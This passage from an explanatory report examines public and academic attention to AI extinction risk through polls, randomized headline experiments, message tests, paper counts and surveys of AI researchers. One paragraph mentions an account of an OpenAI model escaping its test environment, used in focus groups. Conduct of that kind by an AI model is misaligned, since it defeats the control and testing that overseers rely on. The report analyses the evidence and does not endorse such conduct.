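Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger will stay theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. They point out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights. The move was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the court made it. Yank-Jacobs worries that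 only a crisis would have the same effect for AI.

The warnings of September 2026 tested whether anything short of a crisis can turn a theoretical danger into a political one. Jain's poll finished three months earlier. If vivid warnings are enough, a pollster who repeats the question should find that considerably more than 6 per cent of voters put AI in their top two issues, and that more of those voters fear extinction.

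## Experiments on what extinction warnings do to an audience

Repeating Jain's poll question can show whether more voters now rank AI among their top issues, but not whether the warnings are the reason. News coverage and worry may rise together because coverage makes people worry, because editors print what worried readers want, or because something else drives both. ChatGPT's release alone could have increased both, since it gave reporters something to cover and showed the public what AI could do. People also choose what they read, so those who have read a lot about extinction were probably more inclined to fear it in the first place.

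An experiment deals with these problems by randomly choosing who reads a warning. With several thousand people, the two groups will be much alike in age, politics and how worried they already were. Any difference between them afterwards comes from the reading or from luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck would normally produce. Researchers have used this method to test one of the most common complaints about extinction warnings, that they draw attention away from the harm AI already does.

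### The charge of distraction

The journal Nature concluded in a 2023 editorial that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes a moral argument, quoted in the blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She says that AI systems already threaten low-wage workers, disabled people and others with little power, and that waiting for a danger that threatens even the most privileged person in the world implies that the earlier victims did not matter.

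*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) applies the charge to lawmakers. It argues that AI companies fight regulation by pointing to a much larger future harm, whereas tobacco companies cast doubt on the evidence of harm. European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

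Timnit Gebru repeated the charge three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She said they were also lobbying to regulate themselves so that they would not be liable under existing laws. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she told Duran (2026) that the warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if they do not.

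Surveys cannot test these men's motives. Von der Leyen's speech is also weak evidence of cause and effect, because ChatGPT had come out ten months earlier and had changed what politicians said about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the claim that extinction talk distracts people by increasing hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

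However, the charge leads to one easily tested prediction about ordinary readers. Those who have just read that AI may end humanity should care less about biased algorithms, fake videos and lost jobs than those who have not.

### A test with 10,800 readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing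 quality.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. These are the average changes among people who read the extinction headlines:

| What participants rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
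| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the results with an asterisk are statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold three or four of them would appear true by chance even if all were false.

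The extinction headlines modestly raised participants' ratings of existential risk. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point on the five-point scale while the rest give the same answer. The headlines did not make people think AI less capable of causing immediate harm, and in February they made people think it more capable. In all groups, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

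The fall of 0.42 in May narrowly missed significance (an adjusted *P* of 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). After reading about extinction, people seem to have thought that bias or misinformation would matter somewhat less if it occurred. The larger June study did not replicate this. Its results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so an effect as large as May's is unlikely, at least among Americans. However, half of the people in May were British, and each person rated one statement about each kind of outcome, whereas in June everyone rated all of them. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the findings. Extinction headlines may make present harms seem slightly less important to some readers, but there is no sign that they make those harms seem less likely.

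Hoes was hardly trying to vindicate the people who warn of extinction. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the result but criticizes her for announcing it with the phrase "sci-fi doom". It argues that people who are concerned about one danger from AI are usually concerned about others too, which fits the February result. Someone who has just read that AI companies are risking human extinction may more readily believe that they are also careless about privacy.

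These figures cannot rule out one version of the charge. They compare people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, but a newspaper that drops a story about extinction will print something else, perhaps a story about a biased hiring program. If that story would have made readers worry about bias, printing the extinction story instead leaves them less worried than they would have been, even though the extinction story did not change anyone's mind about bias.

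### Which messages make people want to act

Worry about extinction may also do little to help people who want to prevent it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

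Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. A person saw each message three or four times on average, which made it possible to compare all 18 without asking anyone to rank a long list. A message chosen as most and least compelling equally often scores zero.

Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth of the six. These scores are only relative, so the lowest-ranked theme might still persuade people, and the highest-ranked might not move anyone to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages,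 a small sample of what could be said about it. Without one badly received line about an AI therapist, mental health would have scored about zero instead of well below it.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They say warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see that theme fail. But the result also supports a strategy that Seismic had already drawn from surveys in five countries that June. The strategy is to campaign on jobs and children, win rules such as safety testing and independent audits, and rely on the same rules to guard against catastrophe. This nearly reverses the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, since the researchers, who fear extinction, recommend talking about those harms. They concede that such a campaign could achieve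 nothing beyond age limits for chatbots.

### Three proposed reasons

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak. They acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have not tested whether they apply to AI.

One possible explanation for why extinction warnings do less well is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and cling to the views they already hold, so a bold warning may catch their attention and then lead them to dismiss it. The message test gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and messages about them did better than messages about extinction.

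Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, but someone who extends the first month's gain in a straight line expects it to grow only thirteenfold. This error might well make *AI 2027* seem absurd, since its plot depends on AI that speeds up its own improvement. It is less clear why the error should matter for a message of a sentence or two.

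The third reason, that extinction by AI has no link to anyone's own life, has the best support. In August 2025 the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Google searches for "AI regulation" then rose from almost nothing. The 2023 statement on extinction and the Bletchley Park summit had produced no visible rise. A parent can imagine losing a child in this way. Trippenbach and colleagues use the same idea to explain an apparent exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*. It moved public opinion on nuclear war, they argue, because many of its viewers remembered bombed cities.

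Researchers at the University of Michigan have shown that they can create such a link artificially. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own life if some distant risk came about. This made the risk feel closer than reading an ordinary description did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one policy area and 0.38 in the other. The effect on opinions varied much more. Support for policy rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite cybersecurity but by only 0.16 for science funding, and neither subject is extinction. Making a danger feel closer evidently does not always change what people want done about it.

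### Does September 2026 refute the message test?

Less than a year after the message test, a warning of extinction from Coxon reached a vast audience and led senators to propose bans. It now looks wrong to suggest, as Trippenbach and colleagues did, that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging" with such a message. People's fear of death and their difficulty understanding exponential growth did not lessen between October 2025 and September 2026, so neither can be an insurmountable obstacle.

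The ranking of the themes could still be right, because the test was about what would make people act, and viewing or sharing a post shows only attention. Axios also points out that Americans had been growing more negative about AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. If that resentment helped Coxon's post spread, its success fits the advice of Trippenbach and colleagues to start from everyday grievances.

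By September, people warning about AI had an actual incident to cite. After warnings from company heads had failed to persuade conservatives in July 2026, Engagious replaced them in its August focus groups with an account of an OpenAI model's escape from its test environment. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer struck them as implausible scaremongering. However, the change in response cannot be attributed to the incident alone, because Engagious did not assign the two scripts at random and had made other changes, such as openly acknowledging that the subject sounded like science fiction.

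Who gives the warning may also matter. Coxon had resigned, while the company heads whom conservatives distrusted in July were still selling the product. To test this, researchers could show several thousand people the same sentence and attribute it at random to Altman, a former employee, a university professor or nobody. Some participants could also read a second expert who disagrees. Repeating the 18 messages of October 2025 word for word would show whether the extinction theme still ranks last.

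### One reading and years of coverage

Hoes and Gilardi began their experiment after more than a year of headlines about AI and extinction, so even the participants who read nothing in it had probably met the idea before. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five more headlines. If the earlier coverage had already made the public care less about bias, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not have revealed it.

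Participants gave their ratings in the same survey in which they read the headlines, and the paper describes no later follow-up, so it is unclear whether the effect would fade within days or build up with repetition. Participants also read alone, whereas in an availability cascade people react to one another's alarm.

An hour of argument might change opinions more than five headlines do, but the evidence is weaker. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk that Soares gave at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a discussion in which Kestin raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to 57 per cent. Nine of the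 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The study had no comparison group, the speaker helped to write it, and attendees may have given the answer that seemed expected after the talk. The audience was also unusual, since 93 per cent agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, against about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

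The larger gap concerns institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against a simple theory of distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and the attention of regulators. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a front page has room for only a few stories, a foundation can spend a dollar only once, and a parliamentary committee studying superintelligence has less time for discrimination in hiring. There is a little evidence against displacement in newspapers. Bruinsma and colleagues found that Swedish opinion pieces warned more often of both kinds of danger after January 2023, with a larger increase for present harms. Nobody knows whether warnings about present harms would have increased even more if no one had mentioned extinction.

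In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only described the think tank. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement, such as clicks on links and attendance at a webinar, by 28 per cent, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Whether the email stressed ethics or economic competition made no difference. None of the emails was about extinction, but a researcher could send half of the offices a briefing on superintelligence and then see whether they open a later briefing on biased algorithms less often than the other half. This experiment would measure only a few seconds of a staff member's time, whereas Kayser-Bril's complaint is about months of negotiation over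 a law.

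## Counts of research papers

Academics' attention to different dangers is easier to measure than a legislature's, because academics publish much of their work and databases record it. Bibliometrics, the study of a research field by counting its publications, authors and citations, can help show when universities took up existential risk and whether AI was the reason, though the answer depends heavily on what one counts.

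The 2025 review by Jehn and colleagues is the first systematic count of research that uses the field's own terms. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly publications, for "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk". The search covered titles, abstracts and, where available, full text, and returned 3,437 documents, many of them unrelated to the fate of humanity.

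### Sorting papers by their references

To separate the relevant documents from the rest, the researchers used bibliographic coupling, which measures how similar two papers are by how many references they share. Sharing a widely cited reference is weak evidence that two papers cover the same topic, so the researchers used "fractional counting", which divides the weight of each shared reference by the number of times papers in the dataset cite it.

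Suppose two papers share three references. Only these two papers cite the first, an obscure study of crops after a volcanic eruption. Ten documents cite the second, and 50 cite the third, a famous book. The strength of the link between the papers is 1/2 + 1/10 + 1/50 = 0.62, and the obscure study supplies four-fifths of it. If each shared reference counted as 1, the strength would be 3, and the book would count as much as the study.

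A program then grouped the documents into clusters of strongly linked documents. The researchers set aside about half of the 3,437 because they had no meaningful overlap with the main body of work, and also removed tiny clusters and weakly linked documents. They read the titles and abstracts of the rest and voted to remove eight clusters that were mostly about something else, such as the "existential risk" an illness poses to a patient. They later dropped three more, which left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: the field's foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology.

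This procedure removed a lot of noise, but also some of the field's central works, including *The Era of Global Risk* and Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk*, which both fell in the unconnected half. Missing or faulty reference lists in OpenAlex may partly explain this. The researchers reviewed the rejected documents by hand and discuss the important ones, but did not count them in the yearly totals.

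### A small field that grew quickly

The number of documents rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. If the final figure was 150, the number grew by about 23 per cent a year, doubling about every three years and four months.

The number of papers on existential risk fell in 2020, although the total number of scientific papers did not. The pandemic cluster grew that year, while every other cluster shrank or stayed the same size. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers put other dangers aside to work on Covid-19, in some cases outside academia. If so, one urgent danger can draw researchers away from others in a field this small, at least for a year.

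AI is the largest theme, with around a quarter of publications in a typical year, and climate change is close behind. The review states that the emphasis on AI has intensified over time, but also that the clusters' shares have stayed fairly similar since 2010. There is therefore no clear sign that AI was displacing research on other dangers up to 2023. The figure for climate change may be too high, because only two documents in that cluster discuss what an existential risk from climate change would be, and one of them counts threats to the survival of a single person or community as existential. Nuclear war has no cluster, probably because it has its own, older literature.

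Authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60 per cent of the publications. About 75 per cent of authors are men, according to a program that guesses gender from first names, and none of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and David Denkenberger, of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), published the most. Many of the other prolific authors also work on food security, where a small group writes most of the papers, so the totals for some clusters depend on a few people's output. Five of the review's nine authors work at ALLFED or the Cambridge centre, which helps them recognise relevant work but also means they are assessing their own field.

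No journal covers the whole subject. *Futures* is a leading outlet only for the cluster of foundational papers, though it appears to have a broader role when the clusters are combined. *AI & Society* is similarly a leading outlet for the clusters on AI and on reasoning about risk. Jehn and colleagues would like a dedicated journal, but concede that the field may be too small for one, or that researchers may do better to publish where people in other disciplines will read their work.

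### Did ChatGPT speed it up?

This review cannot show whether ChatGPT increased research on existential risk, because the field had already been growing for more than a decade when the chatbot was released. At a steady growth rate of 23 per cent a year, output would have risen from about 122 documents in 2022 to 150 in 2023 even without ChatGPT.

The count also doesn't rule out a large effect, because it ended too soon to detect one. A philosopher who became interested in AI risk in the spring of 2023 still had to write a paper, find a journal and get through peer review. For example, Jehn and colleagues downloaded the data for their review in July 2024, submitted the paper that December, revised it in April 2025 and published it in July, more than a year after the search. Repeating the search now would add two more years of publications to compare with the old trend.

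### What a search for two phrases misses

Bostrom's comparison with dung beetles missed work that does not use the search terms, and a repeat would too. For example, Jehn's review does not count a study he co-wrote on how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, because the study mentions neither "existential risk" nor "global catastrophic risk". Technical papers often omit such terms even when worry about a catastrophe prompted the work.

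Much research on AI risk appears only on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, which scholarly databases do not cover. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 attempt to collect AI research from many sources, which found only a small fraction of it in traditional academic outlets.

Keyword searches can also count too many papers, because some use "existential risk" loosely. Some papers discuss the existential risk to an industry, and most documents in the pandemic cluster use the phrase to mean something very bad rather than in Bostrom's sense. Loose use could distort the trend as well as the total. If politicians and journalists made the phrase fashionable after 2022, more scholars might have used it in papers on other subjects, raising the count without any new research on extinction. The reviewers recommend "global catastrophic risk" as a search term because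 hardly anyone uses it to mean anything else.

One remedy is to have people judge each paper. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) describes a bibliography called The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA). Volunteers read titles and abstracts to decide which papers are relevant, machine learning automates part of the screening, and the list grows every month. In the first ten months, 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts. Jehn and colleagues found the same upward trend in TERRA's hand-picked papers as in their own data, so loose language is unlikely to have produced the growth.

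Shackelford and colleagues describe an "overwhelming volume" of relevant research, whereas *The Era of Global Risk* calls the subject small and neglected. Both descriptions are fair, because many papers, such as those on the spread of influenza, may be relevant to existential risk without being about it.

A much narrower search does show a sharp rise after ChatGPT. *AI Risk Management* (Bernardelli and Giudici, 2025) searched the Scopus database for "AI risk" or "artificial intelligence risk" in titles and keywords, and found 9 documents from 2022, 27 from 2023 and 53 from 2024. This is nearly a sixfold increase in two years, but the counts are small, and the search terms cover other risks besides extinction, such as faulty credit models.

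### The size of the whole

The existential risk literature grew considerably faster than AI research as a whole, though from almost nothing, so its growth does not simply reflect more papers on AI. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by an institute at Stanford University, researchers published about 102,000 papers on AI in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, which is growth of about 9 per cent a year.

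The leading conferences, which matter more than journals in this field, grew faster still. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five of them in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, an increase of about 26 per cent a year. One of the five did not meet in 2014, which exaggerates the increase slightly. Even so, a topic whose output at these conferences grew by 23 per cent a year would have made up a shrinking share of their papers.

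Stanford HAI counts papers on "responsible AI", a category that includes privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety. At six conferences, the number of such papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. At the four general conferences among them, however, their share of all papers was about 8 per cent in 2025, much the same as in 2019.

### Safety papers at AI conferences

AI safety on its own has received much more attention. Two counts published in 2026 used language models to classify every accepted conference paper in their samples by main topic, based on its title and abstract. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, covers 55,794 papers at three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers at ten conferences, including those three, others on language technology,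 and three on AI ethics.

| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Share of all papers (%) | Safety papers at ten conferences | Share of all papers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3 | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7 | 34 | 0.5 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5 | 160 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2 | 580 | 4.0 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1 | 1,282 | 6.4 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3 | – | – |

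The share rose steeply between 2023 and 2024 in both counts. This is about when one would expect an effect from ChatGPT, since a project begun in early 2023 would usually reach a conference late that year or the next. Growth in the size of the conferences cannot explain the rise, because it is measured as a share of papers.

The close agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it would be if their methods were more independent. They overlap in the conferences they cover, use models from the same Chinese developer, DeepSeek, and divide safety into nearly the same subfields. Silva and Oduro checked their results with a model from a different family. It agreed with theirs 98 per cent of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, and 85 per cent of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper. The second figure is less impressive because most of the papers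 passed that test, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Where the models disagreed on the labels under test, one author sided with the original label in 96 of 131 cases. Errors on this scale would matter for a single year's total, but they could hardly produce a thirteenfold rise in share. The trend also looks the same before and after the second round of screening.

Keyword searches seem to have missed much of this work. Stanford HAI, which relies on keywords, found 641 papers on security and safety at the six conferences it covered in 2025. The forum post counts 744 on safety alone at three of those six. Keyword lists go out of date as a field's vocabulary changes, so they are most likely to miss the newest papers.

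The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses a broader definition of AI safety that tries to include everything "in the ballpark". ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* points out that the field has no authoritative journal and no standard category in the main research repositories, so anyone counting papers has to invent a definition. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. The annual number grew by 312 per cent over the period, but the articles still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research.

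ETO has since extended its data to 2024. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of about 56,000. In ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly a tenth of AI research over the same years, so safety's share would be a little under 3 per cent. The same notice reports that research on large language models grew by 886 per cent, far more than safety research did in most leading countries. Safety research may therefore have fallen behind research on the systems that cause the most worry.

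At the other extreme, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI (about 12 per cent) as safety and reliability research. Depending on the count used, safety research can be described as a tiny part of the field or a substantial one. Comparisons over time within a single count are more reliable, and the conference counts show a clear increase.

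### How much of it is about existential risk?

Judged by topic, much less of this research concerns existential risk than the total number of safety papers suggests. Silva and Oduro found 2,182 safety papers, nearly three-quarters of which were on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, were on scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or "control" (keeping a model in check even if it is trying to cause harm). The same four subjects account for 101 of the 2,328 papers in the forum post, or about 4 per cent. This share is higher partly because the post includes 2026.

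These percentages underestimate the share of research that might help prevent a catastrophe. Many researchers took up interpretability because they feared that a superintelligence would hide its goals, but a company might also study it to stop its chatbot from giving customers bad advice. A paper's title and abstract seldom reveal the motive. The forum post considered rating each paper's relevance to existential risk, but reports that language models judged it poorly and that people sometimes disagreed.

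The people who do this work have changed as well. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved had such a link. Most of the growth has therefore come from outside the group that first worried about superintelligence. Data on nationality also suggest this. ETO credits American authors with 21 per cent of safety articles, Chinese authors with 12 per cent and British authors with 4 per cent, while the United States and Britain dominate the literature that uses the words "existential risk". Some articles in ETO's data have no information on nationality, but the gap between the two literatures is wide.

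The conference counts offer some evidence on the charge that talk of extinction displaces work on present harms. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics and ignores harm to Black people in particular. None of the 2,182 safety papers they counted mentions Black communities in its abstract, and 11 per cent mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. They acknowledge that some of this contrast results from their definitions, which assign most work on social bias to ethics.

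Ethics research still grew, from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and its share of all papers rose from just under 5 per cent to 6 per cent. Safety research overtook it only in 2025. At the machine-learning and language conferences alone, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2 per cent that year while the share of safety papers reached 6.4 per cent, which is compatible with safety work displacing ethics work. There is little sign that ethics researchers moved to safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on the two subjects and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one subject.

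Safety's share of conference papers kept rising through 2024 and 2025, when public attention to AI catastrophe had faded, which suggests that academic interest does not depend entirely on the news. ICLR and ICML had both met before Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, so his warning did not affect that year's share of 8.3 per cent. Researchers may be responding to the evidence as AI systems improve, or to the availability of jobs, because companies with a billion users need models that follow instructions. Most papers prompted by the alarm in September will appear in 2027.

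## Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers can worry about a danger without writing about it, so conference papers don't fully show their concerns. Two large surveys asked researchers directly, and their best-known results seem to contradict each other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that the median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparable at 5 per cent. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that only about 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry.

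### Two ways of asking

Katja Grace leads a research project on the future of AI that has run much the same survey several times since 2016. In October 2023 she and her colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered participants $50. O'Donovan's team at University College London offered no payment and chose authors at random from papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. This pool was broader, and included social scientists who study AI and people in other sciences who use it.

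| | Grace and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 11–24 October 2023 | 20 June–22 July 2024 |
| Researchers invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Responses as a share of invitations (%) | 15 | 4 |
| Answers to the question below | 1,321 | 3,718 |
| Question | Probability of extinction or similar | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
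| Result | Median of 5% | 3.4% named existential risk |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and they analysed little more than half of those responses.

Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Including disempowerment brings the question close to Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

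The London researchers sorted thousands of written answers by hand after trying software and finding it unhelpful. They used 51 categories, with up to three for each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1).

The 3 per cent figure for existential risk depends partly on how the coders divided the categories. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4 per cent), advanced AI (2 per cent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 per cent) and human disempowerment (1 per cent). Adding all of these to existential risk gives 12 per cent at most, since one answer could count in several categories. That would be more than malicious use, but a consistent comparison would also merge the four kinds of bad or careless use, which together appeared in nearly 25 per cent of answers. Karanam, who did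 most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

### One researcher, two answers

Grace's survey asks researchers for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, while O'Donovan's asks for the one thing that worries them most, so the same views can produce very different results. Suppose a thousand researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, but worry more about fraud because they think criminals are almost certain to use AI for it on a huge scale within a few years. The median in Grace's survey would be 5 per cent, and nobody would mention existential risk in O'Donovan's. If 34 of them feared extinction more than fraud, 3.4 per cent would mention it, which is the share O'Donovan's London survey found.

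One might object that she should worry more about extinction than fraud, since a 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than fraud could cause. She may think extinction is far off, or that she can't affect it. She may also not really believe her figure, and have given it only to fill in a form. Many of the American voters who told pollsters that extinction was likely, but ranked AI below other issues, may also have answered only because they were asked, without really believing what they said.

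Grace's survey is direct evidence that researchers can hold both views. In it, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six per cent said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other item. Seventy-nine per cent said the same about manipulation of public opinion, which came second, and 73 per cent about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

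O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence, but researchers' main worries do not establish this. In their survey, 51 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is inevitable, and 24 per cent disagreed. Even among those who thought AGI inevitable, only 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not.

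### Concern without much attention

Existential risk was one of many subjects AI researchers raised in 2024 when asked an open question, which is the better measure of attention. It came up a little less often than privacy or biased algorithms. Similarly, only 10.3 per cent of respondents to Grace's survey said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than people (Grace 2025, *FAQ*).

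Seventy per cent of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, though the survey defined such research broadly, including work on interpretability and public policy. After reading a short argument that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. This helps explain how so many researchers could endorse safety research when it made up only about 1.5 per cent of papers at the leading conferences that year.

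The survey results don't show how likely extinction is. AI researchers know how the systems work, but Grace and colleagues point out that they have no special skill at forecasting. In 2023 the researchers surveyed expected AI to need about 22 years before it could prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals, but within three years it was producing results on the Navier–Stokes equations. Having misjudged the pace of progress so badly, they may also have overestimated or underestimated the danger. Grace defends the survey more modestly, as evidence that some AI researchers do worry about extinction. People had often assumed that none did, which, if true, would have been a good reason for the public to relax.

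### How the wording moves the numbers

Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. They had also asked two of these versions in 2022.

| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median in 2022 (%) | Median in 2023 (%) | Mean in 2023 (%) | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5 | 5 | 16.2 | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10 | 10 | 19.4 | 661 |
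| Future AI advances, within 100 years | – | 5 | 14.4 | 655 |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end humanity, so the second probability should be no higher than the first, but its median was twice as high. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but as a group they committed the same conjunction fallacy as YouGov's respondents in 2023.

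The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five researchers answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 63 per cent, the median is 5 and the mean is 16.2. Published p(doom) figures from individuals vary even more widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists, Yann LeCun at below 1 per cent and Roman Yampolskiy at 99 per cent.

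Between 41 and 51 per cent of Grace's respondents, depending on the version, put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Evan Hubinger's estimate was therefore not unusual in size, but it was more extreme than it looks because it covered only the next decade, while theirs covered a century or had no time limit.

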